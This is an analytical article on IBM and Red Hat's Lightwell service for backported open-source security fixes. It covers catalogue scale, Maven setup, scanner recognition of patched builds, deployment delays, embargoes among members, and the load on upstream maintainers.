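The catalogue had more than 6,500 packages at the July launch. IBM expected it to grow "rapidly from thousands to millions" but gave no date. The July figure appears to be the most recent public one. Poireault gave no newer count in October, and neither did IBM and Red Hat in their 1 December announcement, when they began offering the Network subscription through Amazon's online marketplace.

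It is also unclear what the 6,500 includes. IBM describes all the packages as "remediated", but the Network subscription also covers the unpatched libraries in the Validated repository. The companies have not said whether 20 versions of one library count as one package or 20. A target in the millions makes more sense if they count every version.

At launch, there were about three engineers for each package. With a million packages, each of the 20,000 engineers would have 50. The next table shows how long it would take to review a million packages once, assuming a 40-hour week with no other work.

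| Engineers reviewing | Packages each | At one hour per package | At one day per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50 | just over 1 week | 10 weeks |
| 2,000 | 500 | about 12 weeks | about 2 years |
| 200 | 5,000 | about 2.5 years | about 20 years |

The manageable workload in the first row is unrealistic because IBM, on its product page, also assigns the 20,000 engineers to triage, patching, upstream maintenance and release work. The companies have not said how many of them review patches. With 2,000 reviewers, the companies could easily keep their promise of human validation if an hour per package were enough, but would find it hard if each package took a day. An hour may be plenty for a one-line change in a familiar library, but it is not much time to learn how an unfamiliar library worked eight years ago and look for another way to reach the flaw.

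Red Hat would not have to study every package from scratch. Unpatched libraries need no patch review, and one fix may suit many neighbouring versions. An engineer could review that fix once, and a computer could confirm that the other versions received the same change. In BackportBench, 74% of the backports were identical to the original fix or differed only in location. If that held for a million patched packages, about 260,000 would need further adaptation, or 130 for each of 2,000 reviewers. The real number could be higher, since customers may ask for harder backports than those in the benchmark.

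One review is also not enough, because Red Hat may have to patch every affected version of a library again when someone discovers a new flaw. If the catalogue holds 20 affected versions, Red Hat would have to build and test 20 new packages.

Drafting the patches would be the cheap part of the work. In 1Password's study, an attempt and its automatic checks cost $2.11 with one model and $2.81 with the other, so a million attempts would cost less than $3 million, or less than 0.1% of the $5 billion commitment. Those prices do not include confirming that a patch is complete and leaves the application's behaviour intact. Anthropic advised 1Password to test patches by running the code, because inspection alone is not enough, and to keep experts as the final reviewers for now.

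More automatic testing would let Red Hat handle more packages, but small error rates would matter more. If 1% of the patches were wrong, a catalogue of 6,500 patched packages would contain 65 bad ones, and one of a million would contain 10,000. Each bad package would still carry a valid signature, and a customer's scanner might well report the flaw as fixed.

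## July to November 2026: how a fix reaches a running application

After Red Hat publishes a patched library, the customer still has to get it into the application, rebuild the application and deploy it to production. For a library like the insurer's spring-core, somebody has to edit a build file before the first step can happen, although Red Hat's documentation presents that step as automatic. Deployment to production can take months.

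### Two repositories and a suffix

Lightwell Network has a Validated and a Remediated repository for each programming language, and Red Hat recommends choosing between them based on what a library needs.

| Repository | Contents | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | Upstream code that Red Hat has rebuilt without patching it | The library needs a known origin but no security patch yet |
| Remediated | Libraries with backported security fixes | The library needs a fix, but the customer wants to keep its version |

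The number at the end of `5.3.17.rhlw-00001`, the first patched build of 5.3.17, is a counter. When Red Hat fixes another flaw in 5.3.17, it publishes `5.3.17.rhlw-00002`, which also includes the earlier patches.

The counter shows the order of the builds but not which flaws they fix, and it restarts for each upstream version. For instance, Spring 5.3.18 already includes the fix for Spring4Shell, while 5.3.17 needs it backported. Build 00002 of 5.3.17 might therefore be no safer than build 00001 of 5.3.18.

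### Coverage and access

Before setting anything up, a customer can run Lightwell Lens, a tool that compares an application's dependencies with the Lightwell catalogue. Red Hat's *Get started with Lightwell Network* recommends it for checking "coverage" but does not define the word. Beyond a match on the name spring-core, the insurer would need to know whether the catalogue has a patched build of 5.3.17 and whether that build fixes CVE-2025-41249.

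Red Hat limits access by membership. Each member organisation gets an entitlement certificate linked to its ID, and a build tool that requests a repository outside the membership receives the error "403 Forbidden". Red Hat tells members to configure this certificate in their build tool, but its instructions for Java don't include that step. They use only the username and token of a service account, which is a login for a program instead of a person. The service account and the certificate may be linked internally.

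A company that lets its subscription lapse would presumably lose access to the repositories. If its build files still named `5.3.17.rhlw-00001`, a new build would fail unless the company had kept its own copy of the library.

### One Maven build

Red Hat's *Configure your Java build tool to use the Lightwell Network repository* gives the steps for Maven. For the insurer's claims application, they would go like this:

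1. A developer creates a service account with Red Hat and notes the username and token.
2. In Maven's `settings.xml` file, the developer adds the address of the Remediated repository and activates it.
3. In the same file, the developer enters the username and token under the same identifier as the repository, so that Maven can match them.
4. The developer runs `mvn dependency:resolve`, which fetches the application's libraries and lists them.

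The settings file is separate from the application, so nothing in the application has changed so far. Unfortunately, the vulnerable library hasn't changed either. The list would still contain this entry:

`org.springframework:spring-core:jar:5.3.17`

Spring Security's own build file specifies version 5.3.17. Maven treats `5.3.17.rhlw-00001` as a different version, which nobody has requested. IBM expects customers to use the Lightwell repositories alongside the public ones, so Maven fetches the original 5.3.17 from the public repository, and the build succeeds without any warning.

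In its last step, Red Hat tells users of the Remediated repository to add a patched dependency to their project and check that the suffix appears. The insurer's developers could do that with an entry in `pom.xml`, the application's build file:

```xml
<dependencyManagement>
  <dependencies>
    <dependency>
      <groupId>org.springframework</groupId>
      <artifactId>spring-core</artifactId>
      <version>5.3.17.rhlw-00001</version>
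    </dependency>
  </dependencies>
</dependencyManagement>
```

According to Apache, the `dependencyManagement` section sets the version Maven uses wherever a library turns up in the dependency tree. It does not make spring-core a direct dependency. The next time the developer lists the libraries, the entry should read:

`org.springframework:spring-core:jar:5.3.17.rhlw-00001`

The login library's team could instead declare the patched version in that library. Apache explains that without a managed version, Maven uses the version with the shortest path from the application. The path through the login library has two steps and the path through Spring Security has three, so Maven would choose the patched version. Other applications that use the login library might get it too. But if the claims application already named 5.3.17 as a direct dependency, Maven would use that flawed version because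 its path has only one step.

Gradle, another build tool for Java, has the same problem. Red Hat tells Gradle users to list the Lightwell repository above the public one "to prioritize patched versions". The order determines where Gradle looks first, but it does not turn a request for 5.3.17 into a request for the patched build.

### Does the application have to change?

Red Hat's *Build tool integration benefits* promises that customers "never have to modify" their application code. It also says that, after a single configuration change, build tools automatically pull patched libraries the next time they resolve dependencies. Red Hat repeats the second claim in its description of the patch lifecycle.

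Automatic delivery is plausible for the Validated repository, whose libraries apparently keep their upstream version numbers. If the build tool checks that repository first, it can pick up Red Hat's copy of 5.3.17 without any change to the build file. For the Remediated repository, the claim of automatic delivery conflicts with Red Hat's instruction to add the dependency. When build 00002 comes out, someone has to change the version number again or write a program to do it.

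Marušák (2026) of Red Hat acknowledges in *Manage Java transitive dependencies with Lightwell rebuilds* that, although direct dependencies are straightforward to update, many companies get stuck on the hundreds of transitive ones. The strategies in the 3 November article include "scripted pinning with generated BOMs".

A BOM here is a Maven bill of materials, not an SBOM. Red Hat describes it as a build file that lists versions of libraries tested to work together. Maven uses it to decide what goes into a program. With scripted pinning, a script would presumably look up the patched builds for an application's libraries and write their versions into a BOM, which the application then imports. Marušák presents auditability as a benefit. A company that keeps each generated file could show an auditor which patched versions it was using on a given date.

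Developers can also set versions by hand. The *Dependency Management* guide for Dataverse, an open-source research data platform, lists four ways to do this in Maven. It calls the first "typically a bad idea" and the second a last resort.

| Method | What the insurer would edit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Declare spring-core as a direct dependency | The application's build file | The file lists a library that the application's own code may not use |
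| Exclude the old spring-core | The application's build file | The program fails if nothing else supplies the library |
| Set the version in `dependencyManagement` | The application's build file, after every new patch | Hundreds of libraries could mean hundreds of entries |
| Import a BOM | The build file once, then the BOM | Someone has to generate or maintain the BOM |

None of these methods changes the application's Java code, so Red Hat's promise holds if "application code" means only the Java code. But most development teams keep the build file with the code and review changes to it in the same way, so developers will still have work to do.

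Even for the Java code, "never" is too strong. Suppose the claims application has a method that only managers should call, but clerks have been using it for years because the flaw in spring-core disabled the check. A correct patch makes the check work, and the clerks lose access. The developers may then have to change the application so that the clerks can do their jobs.

Some tools can swap in a patched library without changing the build file. JFrog's *Zero-Touch Remediation* describes a feature of Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores a company's libraries. When Artifactory receives a request for the original version, it can supply a patched build instead. If there are several candidates, it picks the one with the lowest vulnerability score. If none would reduce the number of known flaws, it supplies the original, according to JFrog's *Zero-Touch Remediation Overview*.

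This comes close to what Red Hat promises. But the suppliers JFrog lists for the patched builds are Chainguard, Echo, TuxCare and Seal Security. Lightwell is not among them, even though IBM (2026) named JFrog as a Lightwell partner in July.

### How a scanner can recognise the fix

A scanner that checks only the upstream version number will treat `5.3.17.rhlw-00001` as the original 5.3.17 and report flaws that the build already fixes, as some scanners do with Red Hat's OpenSSH packages. A scanner that treats every version with a Lightwell suffix as fixed will miss flaws that remain. In the example below, build 00001 fixes only flaw A, while build 00002 fixes both A and B, so that scanner would miss flaw B in build 00001.

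| Build | Flaws present | Reported from the upstream number alone | Reported if the scanner trusts any suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| `5.3.17` | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| `5.3.17.rhlw-00001` | B | A and B | None |
| `5.3.17.rhlw-00002` | None | A and B | None |

The missed flaw in the second row is more dangerous than the false alarms, and a company can easily cause such a miss by setting its scanner to ignore all Lightwell builds. To report every row correctly, a scanner needs a record of which build fixed which flaw.

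Red Hat publishes that information for patched Java libraries in OSV, a standard format for listing the affected and fixed versions of a package. Its help page doesn't mention an equivalent for Python or any scanner that uses the file. OSV's public database also has at least one record that appears to come from Lightwell, so scanners that use that database might get some of the information without extra work.

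Red Hat publishes VEX files for its own products, but the Lightwell help page lists none for patched libraries. In July, Red Hat's product page for Lightwell listed no security advisories either.

Red Hat's certification of scanners helps only partly. The policy also requires certified scanners to recognise the company's versions of Maven libraries, but the VEX lookup that Red Hat recommends depends on which Red Hat product a component belongs to. The insurer's claims application is not a Red Hat product, so it is unclear what a scanner should look up.

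Red Hat also warns that even certified scanners can report false positives for Java libraries, because the file name or the description inside the file may lack Red Hat's version number. The warning concerns libraries in its operating system packages, but a Lightwell library could similarly lose its suffix if a build tool renamed or repackaged the file.

Other suppliers show what better support could look like. HeroDevs publishes VEX statements in the OpenVEX format for the vulnerabilities it fixes. HeroDevs notes that two common scanners, Trivy and Grype, can read this format, but customers have to configure them to load the statements. JFrog's scanner, Xray, marks a flaw as "Patched" if JFrog's database confirms that the exact build fixes it. JFrog's *Interpreting Remediation in Scan Results* warns that other companies' scanners may still report the original flaw.

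When IBM and Red Hat brought the Network subscription to Amazon's marketplace in December, they described it as complementing existing scanners, but those scanners may not recognise the patched builds. The insurer could check by scanning the claims application before and after the change. If the second scan still reported the flaw, the insurer's developers would have to check the OSV data and record an exception for that flaw in that build only.

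### From a patched build to production

Hellekson, Lightwell's general manager, thinks many customers will find deployment the harder part. In a Red Hat article, he writes that customers may get a certified fix in 24 hours but are "still exposed" if they take six to nine months to put a patch into production. Neither figure comes from a published measurement, and the 24 hours is not a guarantee.

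The arithmetic supports his point, though. Suppose a fix used to take 30 days to arrive, and the insurer needs another 180 days to deploy it. Getting the fix in one day shortens the total from 210 days to 181, a 14% reduction. If the insurer could also deploy it in two weeks, the total would be 15 days.

Hellekson compares Lightwell to a "firehose" that can deliver more fixes than a company can handle. He recommends starting with the Network subscription, then shortening tests and approvals, and only then moving to the Clearinghouse. He thinks companies that take more than a couple of weeks to deploy a patch should reconsider how they work. The preparations he lists include a standard operating system, automatic compliance checks and rollbacks, containers, and continuous scanning. Red Hat sells products for all of these, and consulting to help set them up. The advice can still be sound, but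 it suggests that the subscription is only part of the cost.

It also complicates the case for Lightwell. A company with strict certification and rare release windows has the strongest reason to avoid an upgrade, but the same rules can delay a backport, even though a backport requires less testing. Other companies, in Black Duck's survey, release code daily but are still slow to update their libraries. A small patch that their developers trust might help them more than a new deployment system.

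Developers can do some testing on their own machines before involving anyone else. *Test Lightwell dependency upgrades locally* (Parzygnat, 2026) presents a sample project for trying out updated libraries with Artifactory and Podman, a program that runs containers. Testing locally avoids the wait for a shared test system but cannot reproduce everything that happens in production.

Netflix has gone much further. *From Lag to Lightning* (Perez Alcolea and Chipman, 2025) describes how the company deploys the latest versions of its dependencies within hours, across thousands of code repositories and without human steps. The paper's summary gives no failure rate, and Netflix was installing the latest versions, not backports. Being able to do this safely reduces a company's need for Lightwell, so the companies that need Lightwell most will probably find Netflix's approach hardest to copy.

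### Red Hat's demonstration

Red Hat illustrates the intended process with an online demonstration set at a fictional company, Acme Corp, where an employee named Dinesh manages 29 applications. Overnight, Lightwell releases fixes for 14 CVEs, which lead to 298 patches across the applications. By morning, the system has merged 286 of them automatically, and the other 12 are waiting for a person's approval.

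The demonstration follows two applications through these steps:

1. Red Hat's Trusted Profile Analyzer compares the fixes with each application's SBOM to find the affected applications.
2. An AI agent analyses the change, opens a merge request and starts the tests.
3. For an internal program that manages staff benefits, the system approves the merge request once all checks pass. For a wire-transfer service, Dinesh has to approve it.
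4. The system builds the new versions and puts them into production, then closes the ticket.

The demonstration ends with the slogan "90 days to 9 minutes". It is scripted, so it shows how the products could fit together, not how fast or reliably they work at a real company. Red Hat does not explain where the 90 days come from or what happens within the nine minutes. The automatic merges ran overnight, so the nine minutes may cover only part of the process. If they covered only Dinesh's 12 approvals, he would have 45 seconds for each, too little to review a change to a system that transfers money.

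All 298 patches in the demonstration succeed, with no failed test, false alarm or rollback. A more useful version would include a patch that passes the tests and then breaks an application.

### Speed against the spread of a bad patch

Automatic merging makes the most sense when attackers are already using a flaw, because each day of waiting for approval gives them more time to exploit it. Manual review may not catch much anyway when a tired employee has to click "approve" 298 times. Automating the routine cases also gives employees more time to review the important ones.

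One mistake can spread widely before anyone notices. If each of the demonstration's 298 patches puts one fix into one application, the average fix goes into about 21 of the 29 applications, so a bad fix would reach about that many without human approval.

The damage depends on the mistake. A patch that breaks a visible function will probably bring complaints within hours, and a company with automatic rollback can return to the old version. An incomplete fix leaves the application about as exposed as before, but the company may stop looking for the flaw because it believes the flaw is fixed. A patch that adds a new vulnerability is worst, since there may be no outward sign of trouble to trigger a rollback.

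An attacker could also exploit the automation. According to a security specialist at Suzu Labs cited by ReversingLabs, several supply-chain attacks since March 2026 have targeted build systems and publishing credentials instead of known CVEs. If an attacker gained control of a trusted supplier's build system, customers who merged the supplier's updates automatically would be the first to install the malicious code. Checking the signature would not help if the attacker could get the package signed.

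Some companies therefore wait before they use any new release. JFrog offers a policy that blocks very new packages and selects the latest "mature" version, because malicious code can go undetected for a while after release. Applied to Lightwell, such a policy would also delay every security fix. Exempting Lightwell's repository would avoid the delay, but the insurer would then depend more on Red Hat's checks.

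A staged release is a reasonable compromise. The insurer could merge a patch automatically into a few internal applications with good tests, wait a day, and then continue with the rest. If attackers were already using the flaw, it could skip the wait. It should choose the first applications carefully, because internal applications can be sensitive too. Acme's benefits program, which gets its patches automatically, would probably hold personal data about the whole staff.

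### Virtual patching while a fix is on its way

Companies that cannot deploy a fix quickly can try to block attacks before they reach the application by using a virtual patch. This is a rule in a network security system that recognises and stops traffic meant to exploit a particular flaw, but leaves the vulnerable code in place.

Palo Alto Networks, a network security company, joined Lightwell on 24 June 2026 to supply network protection. The partners call the arrangement "shield-and-fix". Palo Alto Networks blocks attempts to exploit a flaw, and Lightwell supplies a software fix that customers test and install. According to Red Hat's announcement, the protection can be in place on the day someone discovers a vulnerability, before an official patch exists. It can also cover commercial software and medical or industrial devices, for which Lightwell has no patches.

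In July, IBM described a broader aim of updating network rules, cloud systems and deployment pipelines at the same time once a fix is ready. The June plan would be better for a flaw that attackers already know about, because customers need the shield most while they have no fix. Both announcements describe intentions more than results. In the June announcement, Palo Alto Networks cautions that its unreleased features may arrive late or not at all.

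A virtual patch works best when an attack looks different from normal traffic. The known Spring4Shell attack, for example, sends a web request with unusual property names, which a rule can block. But attackers may find a variation that the rule misses, and a rule that is too broad can block real customers. The patch also can't block requests that bypass the security system, such as those from another program on the same server.

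The permission flaw in the insurer's spring-core would be much harder to block this way, because a clerk's forbidden request to approve a claim could look exactly like a manager's permitted one. Unless the rule could also check whether the sender was a manager, it would have to block both requests or let both through.

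## October 2026: the clearinghouse opens, and who gets a fix first

On 6 October 2026, IBM and Red Hat announced that Lightwell had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used Java libraries. They also opened the Clearinghouse, the higher of Lightwell's two subscription tiers, to companies outside the financial industry. Its members can request fixes and install them while the flaws are still secret. Subscribers to the lower tier, Lightwell Network, can also get Red Hat's fixes before the upstream project does. Companies with neither subscription usually have to wait for the project to release a fix.

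### What the figure of 400 covers

*Java library vulnerabilities* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that the companies did not name the libraries or give CVE numbers, severity ratings or a time frame. In November, Red Hat's Lightwell page still had no list. Details might appear in the OSV file that Red Hat publishes for its patched Java libraries, but an entry there would reveal any flaw still under embargo. Anthropic dealt with the same problem by posting a hash of each unpublished finding, and IBM and Red Hat could do the same.

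Two earlier figures give a rough idea of the pace. On 4 August, IBM (2026) reported fixes for 64 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities. Hall (2026) reports in *Lightwell Finds and Fixes 400+ Previously Unknown Java Vulnerabilities* that the October count was 300 in the draft journalists received on Friday and 400 in the final version on Monday.

| Date | Flaws fixed | Average per day since the previous figure |
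|---|---|---|
| 4 August | 64 | – |
| 2 October | 300 | 4 |
| 5 October | more than 400 | at least 33 |

Hall presents the jump as proof of how fast AI finds flaws. But that would mean the companies found, fixed and backported flaws about eight times as fast over that weekend as in the two months before. More likely, somebody updated an old figure or added a batch that engineers had already finished.

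IBM also describes the finds loosely, calling them "vulnerabilities" in one place and "bugs" in another, although many bugs are of no use to an attacker. The companies have a reason to fix minor weaknesses, since they expect AI agents to combine several of them into one serious attack. Still, flaws that only crash a program matter much less than flaws that let an attacker take over a server, and outsiders can't tell which kind is more common among the 400.

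It is unclear who found the 400 flaws. In July, Red Hat engineer Máirín Duffy said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that Red Hat scanned its own products with AI, but that for outside libraries its "design partners" were bringing in flaws they had found. In October, IBM credited itself and Red Hat with finding the 400. The companies may have begun their own search after July, or the total may include flaws that customers found.

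If the figure of 400 fixes is accurate, Lightwell can at least produce many fixes. For comparison, Anthropic knew in early November of patches for 629 of the flaws it had reported, across all programming languages. But Lightwell's total can include patches that Red Hat has released to customers and no maintainer has yet accepted. IBM did not say how many of the 400 fixes upstream projects had accepted, or how many customers had installed them.

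By the August announcement, the catalogue had grown from 6,500 to more than 8,000 "validated and remediated package versions", so the companies seem to count each version of a library separately.

### Who can join

In July, IBM limited the Clearinghouse to the financial services industry and planned to add other industries in phases, including government, healthcare and telecommunications. Even financial companies had to qualify, because of what the news site FOSS Force described as "specialized legal, geographic, and disclosure requirements".

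Sources differ on who can join the Clearinghouse under the October rules. Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream Maintainers to Act*, wrote that any enterprise could now sign up. Red Hat's page calls the Clearinghouse "selective" and "generally available to eligible organizations", but does not list the conditions. In late October, IBM's product page still listed it as reserved for preselected customers in critical infrastructure, though that text was probably out of date. Red Hat's description is the most recent and the most cautious, and it suggests that companies in other industries can now apply but that Red Hat can turn them down.

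| Date | Lightwell Network | Lightwell Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | On sale to any organisation | Qualified financial companies |
| August 2026 | Also free for some US universities, NGOs and think tanks | No change announced |
| October 2026 | No change announced | Eligible organisations, including those outside finance |
| December 2026 | Also on sale through Amazon's marketplace | No change announced |

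Clearinghouse members can request work on particular flaws and packages within a scope Red Hat approves. They also get help verifying and disclosing flaws, and access to a technical account manager. Rudra adds that members learn of flaws before the public does and know when a fix will arrive.

The free programme covers more than 185 research universities and 100 large NGOs and think tanks in the United States. IBM argues that many of these institutions lack the engineers to keep up with the flaws AI discovers. Participants get the same signed libraries, source code and SBOMs as Network subscribers, and they do not have to show IBM their own code or research data.

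This helps institutions that would struggle to write backports themselves. But it reaches fewer than about 300 organisations in one country, and a school district or a university in another country would not qualify. The programme also does little for the maintainers who have to review Lightwell's fixes.

### From a customer's report to a signed build

Poireault lists seven steps in the Clearinghouse workflow. Suppose the insurer becomes a member, scans its claims application with an AI model and finds an unpublished flaw in spring-core 5.3.17. The process would then go like this:

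1. The insurer reports the flaw with the name and version of the package. Red Hat's general guidelines for reporters also ask how to reproduce a flaw, how an attacker could use it and what damage it would do.
2. Red Hat checks whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether it affects 5.3.17, then decides what to do about it.
3. Red Hat writes a patch for 5.3.17. Nobody has fixed this flaw before, so there is no upstream patch to adapt.
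4. Red Hat works with Spring's developers to make sure that the fix is technically acceptable and suits the project.
5. Red Hat builds the corrected library on its own systems.
6. Red Hat signs the library and adds a record of its origin.
7. The insurer installs the library and puts the application into production.

Duffy said Red Hat had built a system of AI agents to automate triage and repairs, and that it passed the tricky cases to human experts. To keep its promise that a person validates every AI-written patch, Red Hat would therefore need somebody to check the easy cases too.

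In this workflow, Red Hat consults the upstream project before it builds the package. Red Hat's documentation for the Network subscription gives a different order, in which the company distributes the patched library, then submits the patch upstream, then makes the flaw public. Both accounts can be correct if Red Hat talks to the maintainers privately before the build and formally submits the patch afterwards.

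Maintainers know their code best, so if Red Hat consults Spring's developers early, they can point out a mistake in the patch before the insurer installs it. If they see the patch only after Red Hat distributes it, Red Hat may have to issue a corrected build, and its customers would have to test and deploy the library again.

### An embargo among competing firms

Red Hat's embargo policy limits information about an embargoed flaw to people who need to know. Red Hat also needs permission from whoever reported the flaw to share that information with a third party.

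The policy does not mention Lightwell, and it is hard to apply to a service whose customers receive fixes early. Suppose one bank reports a flaw in a library that a competing bank also uses. The second bank needs the fix, but Red Hat must get the reporting bank's permission before sharing it. If that bank refuses, Red Hat could have a finished patch that it is not allowed to offer to another paying member. The members' contracts may settle this in advance.

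The first bank has good reason to agree, since it will want other members to share their findings in return. Its main worry is probably that a competitor will learn which software it runs. Red Hat offers members "anonymized request visibility", which presumably lets them see each other's requests without names. But in a group of a dozen banks, a request for an unusual library or a very old version might identify the bank that made it.

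The risk of a leak grows with the number of members. As an illustration, suppose each member has a 1% chance of leaking a given flaw before the agreed date, independently of the others. For *n* members:

`chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99^n`

If each member has a 1% chance of leaking a given secret, the chance that it leaks is about 10% with 11 members, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. The 1% is invented and may be far too high, but even at 0.1%, a group of 300 would leak about a quarter of its secrets.

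Leaks can easily be accidental. Red Hat gives the example of someone filing a public bug report before anyone realises the bug is a vulnerability. Red Hat's security team then has to work out whether the embargo is broken and what to do next.

An outsider can also find the same flaw independently, and AI has made this more likely. Akrites is an industry project for fixing open-source vulnerabilities. Its open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, estimates that finding a serious flaw in a major project used to take an expert weeks and now takes a machine minutes. If that is even roughly right, a two-month embargo is much riskier than it was a few years ago.

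The members' contracts do not bind maintainers, some of whom dislike embargoes. *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) reports that the maintainer of libxml2, a widely used library for reading the XML data format, rejected security embargoes. It links this to how few of the organisations that use open-source software help sustain it. If Lightwell reported a flaw to a project with such a policy, the maintainer could make it public immediately, even if every bank in the Clearinghouse wanted more time.

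### Members first, then everyone else

Julio Guijarro of Red Hat told The Stack that Lightwell's fixes go to paying members first and then upstream. On this view, a company can pay for support or wait for the upstream patch, the same choice it has with Linux.

The comparison leaves out that Lightwell's members pay to get fixes early, as well as to have them adapted to older versions. In 2023, Red Hat wrote that its fixes for RHEL were "applied upstream first" and then backported. RHEL customers paid for the adaptation, but they did not normally get a fix before the upstream project did.

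There is a reasonable case for this, since members' fees support work that might not happen otherwise. According to Duffy, Lightwell is meant partly for less exciting libraries that companies depend on but few people examine. Red Hat also submits the fixes upstream, so non-members eventually benefit without paying. Under Red Hat's *Scope of Coverage*, the company maintains a fix itself until the upstream project accepts a suitable one.

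The head start also puts non-members at risk, because a patch shows where the flaw is. Members receive source code as well as finished libraries, so they can compare the code before and after the fix. A dishonest employee or an intruder in a member's network could use the comparison to attack companies that have not heard of the flaw. If Red Hat follows its documented order for embargoed flaws, Network subscribers also get the patched libraries before disclosure, so many more people could do this than the Clearinghouse's members alone.

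Suppose members get a fix 15 days after a report and the flaw becomes public on day 60. For 45 days, non-members run vulnerable software while many other organisations have the information needed to attack it. A member that can deploy the fix in a week is protected against the flaw on day 22. If the insurer needs 180 days, it remains vulnerable until day 195, more than four months after the flaw becomes public.

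A longer embargo would help slow members like the insurer, but it would leave non-members exposed longer. Red Hat could instead release each fix to everyone on the same day. Its customers would still get backports, signed builds and a way to request fixes, but they would lose the chance to patch before attackers read the public notice. A bank may value that chance most.

Companies on old versions may still have to wait after the public release. Red Hat promises to submit fixes to "current" upstream projects, and Spring no longer releases free fixes for version 5.3. Without a Lightwell subscription, the insurer might find the fix only in a version it could not easily install. Red Hat plans to publish the patch along with the vulnerability, so the insurer's developers could copy it into their own build. They would then have to maintain that build themselves, which is the work Lightwell is supposed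 to spare them.

Paying members also influence which flaws Red Hat fixes. Clearinghouse customers get "priority review", and the time engineers spend on a bank's request cannot go to a flaw that may affect more people. Red Hat's published criteria for ranking flaws do not cover how it weighs customer requests against the number of people affected. Some preference for paying customers is normal in a commercial service, but it is harder to reconcile with the companies' broader promise to secure open source for everyone.

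### If a project rejects the fix

Red Hat can propose a fix, but the upstream project decides whether to accept it. Josh Bressers, host of *Open Source Security*, used to work on Red Hat's security team. He recalls that in about 2004, upstream developers would reject patches he thought were correct and fix the problem differently.

Duffy thinks the developers should make the final decision because they have to maintain the code. Each project also has its own rules for how contributors format and divide up their changes. Duffy doubts that AI agents can replace the relationships Red Hat's engineers have built with these projects over decades.

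Suppose Red Hat fixes a flaw in `5.3.17.rhlw-00001`, and Spring's developers later fix it differently. Red Hat could keep its own patch, but its customers would run code that behaves differently from Spring's and that only Red Hat maintains. It could instead replace the patch with a backport of Spring's fix in build 00002, but its customers would have to test the library again. On the podcast, Duffy warned about the first outcome, in which a customer ends up "carrying a fork that has its own risks".

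A single rejected patch is a small burden, but many would take a lot of work to maintain. If upstream projects rejected a tenth of the 400 fixes, and each of those 40 flaws affected ten versions, Red Hat would have to maintain 400 patched versions on its own and make sure that every later security fix worked with its earlier changes.

IBM says on its product page that contributing fixes upstream avoids "fragmentation or delay", but this works only if maintainers accept the fixes reasonably quickly. Trail of Bits has reported how many of its AI-assisted patches maintainers accepted. The same figure for Lightwell would show how serious the problem of private forks is.

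### More reports than maintainers can handle

Some fixes may wait for months because nobody has time to review them. Contributors used to write patches themselves, which limited how many they sent. Duffy estimates that a person with AI could now produce 100 proposed code changes in a couple of hours. Many projects depend on volunteers, and even projects with company funding don't usually set aside time to review 100 changes in a week.

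Bressers receives many AI-written vulnerability reports and finds them almost infuriating. They are very long, and he resents reading something the sender did not bother to write. Duffy says some projects automatically close reports if they can tell that a human did not file them. Good AI reports may be lost along with the bad ones.

In 2025, maintainers complained mostly about reports of flaws that did not exist, but by July 2026 Bressers was seeing much better reports. Duffy credits newer models, better software for running them, and projects that explain in their repositories how people use the code and what counts as a security problem.

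But better reports can mean more work for maintainers. They can dismiss a false report once they recognise it, but a real flaw needs a patch, tests, a new release and a public notice.

cURL, a tool for transferring data, has billions of installations. On 1 July 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, began a month-long pause in which the project would accept no security reports and do no security work. Bressers said the team was burnt out. During the pause, a researcher who found a serious flaw in cURL could not report it in the usual way.

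On 5 October, the day before the Lightwell announcement, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Google had suspended its bug bounty for open-source software because of AI vulnerability reports. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Bounties work well when flaws take rare skill to find, but when AI makes them easy to find, the payments can attract more reports than the staff can check.

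Lightwell could reduce this burden by confirming that a flaw is real, combining duplicate reports from several members and sending the maintainer a tested patch. Poireault says one of the initiative's aims is to reduce the number of inaccurate reports maintainers receive.

But somebody still has to review the patch. If one library received 20 of the 400 fixes and each took two hours to review, a volunteer with five spare hours a week would need eight weeks. During an embargo, the volunteer also could not ask for help in public. Red Hat could do more for such a project by paying an engineer to help review patches than by sending more of them.

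### How other schemes pay for fixes and release them

Bressers counted about ten similar projects that had appeared in the weeks before the July podcast. They differ mainly in who pays and who benefits first.

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that hosts many open-source projects, launched Akrites on 25 June. Its backers include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. IBM, Red Hat and two of Lightwell's early adopters, Citi and JPMorganChase, are also members, as is Chainguard, which sells patched open-source software. Poireault (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that the project would begin accepting AI-powered vulnerability reports that month.

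Akrites presents its work as a joint effort to make everyone safer, while Lightwell is a product for subscribers. But if Akrites shares embargoed flaws with its backers, it will face some of the same problems. A large group of companies, some of which compete with each other, would know about flaws that the public does not.

Alpha-Omega is a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, funded by large cloud and AI companies, according to The Stack. It gives grants to open-source projects for security work. The projects normally publish the fixes in their own releases, so users don't have to pay for them. The Linux Foundation has announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, one four-hundredth of IBM's $5 billion commitment.

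TuxCare, a commercial rival, offers Endless Lifecycle Support, which patches operating systems and other software after official support ends. FOSS Force considers it broader than Lightwell because it covers many Linux distributions, and describes Lightwell as tied mainly to IBM and Red Hat products. Lightwell seems less tied to those products when it comes to Java libraries, since the insurer could use it with an ordinary Maven installation.

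| Scheme | Who backs or pays for it | Who gets the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM, Red Hat and subscribers | Members first, then the upstream project and the public |
| Akrites | Technology, telecommunications and financial companies | Intended to protect everyone who uses critical open-source software |
| Alpha-Omega | Cloud and AI companies, through grants | Normally everyone, through the projects' own releases |
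| TuxCare | Subscribers | Customers who run software that has lost official support |

Grants to a project like Spring would make its current version safer, but they would not by themselves produce a fix for the insurer's older version, 5.3.17. Lightwell and TuxCare sell such fixes. The two approaches could work well together if a publicly funded effort fixed the flaw upstream and a commercial service then backported the fix. Everyone would get the upstream fix at the same time, and the backport would be less likely to become a private fork.

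Ashesh Badani of Red Hat told The Stack that he expected a "shakeout" to leave two or three such groups, with some duplicate effort until then. A maintainer might get reports from Lightwell, Akrites and Anthropic in one week and have to work out that all three describe the same flaw.
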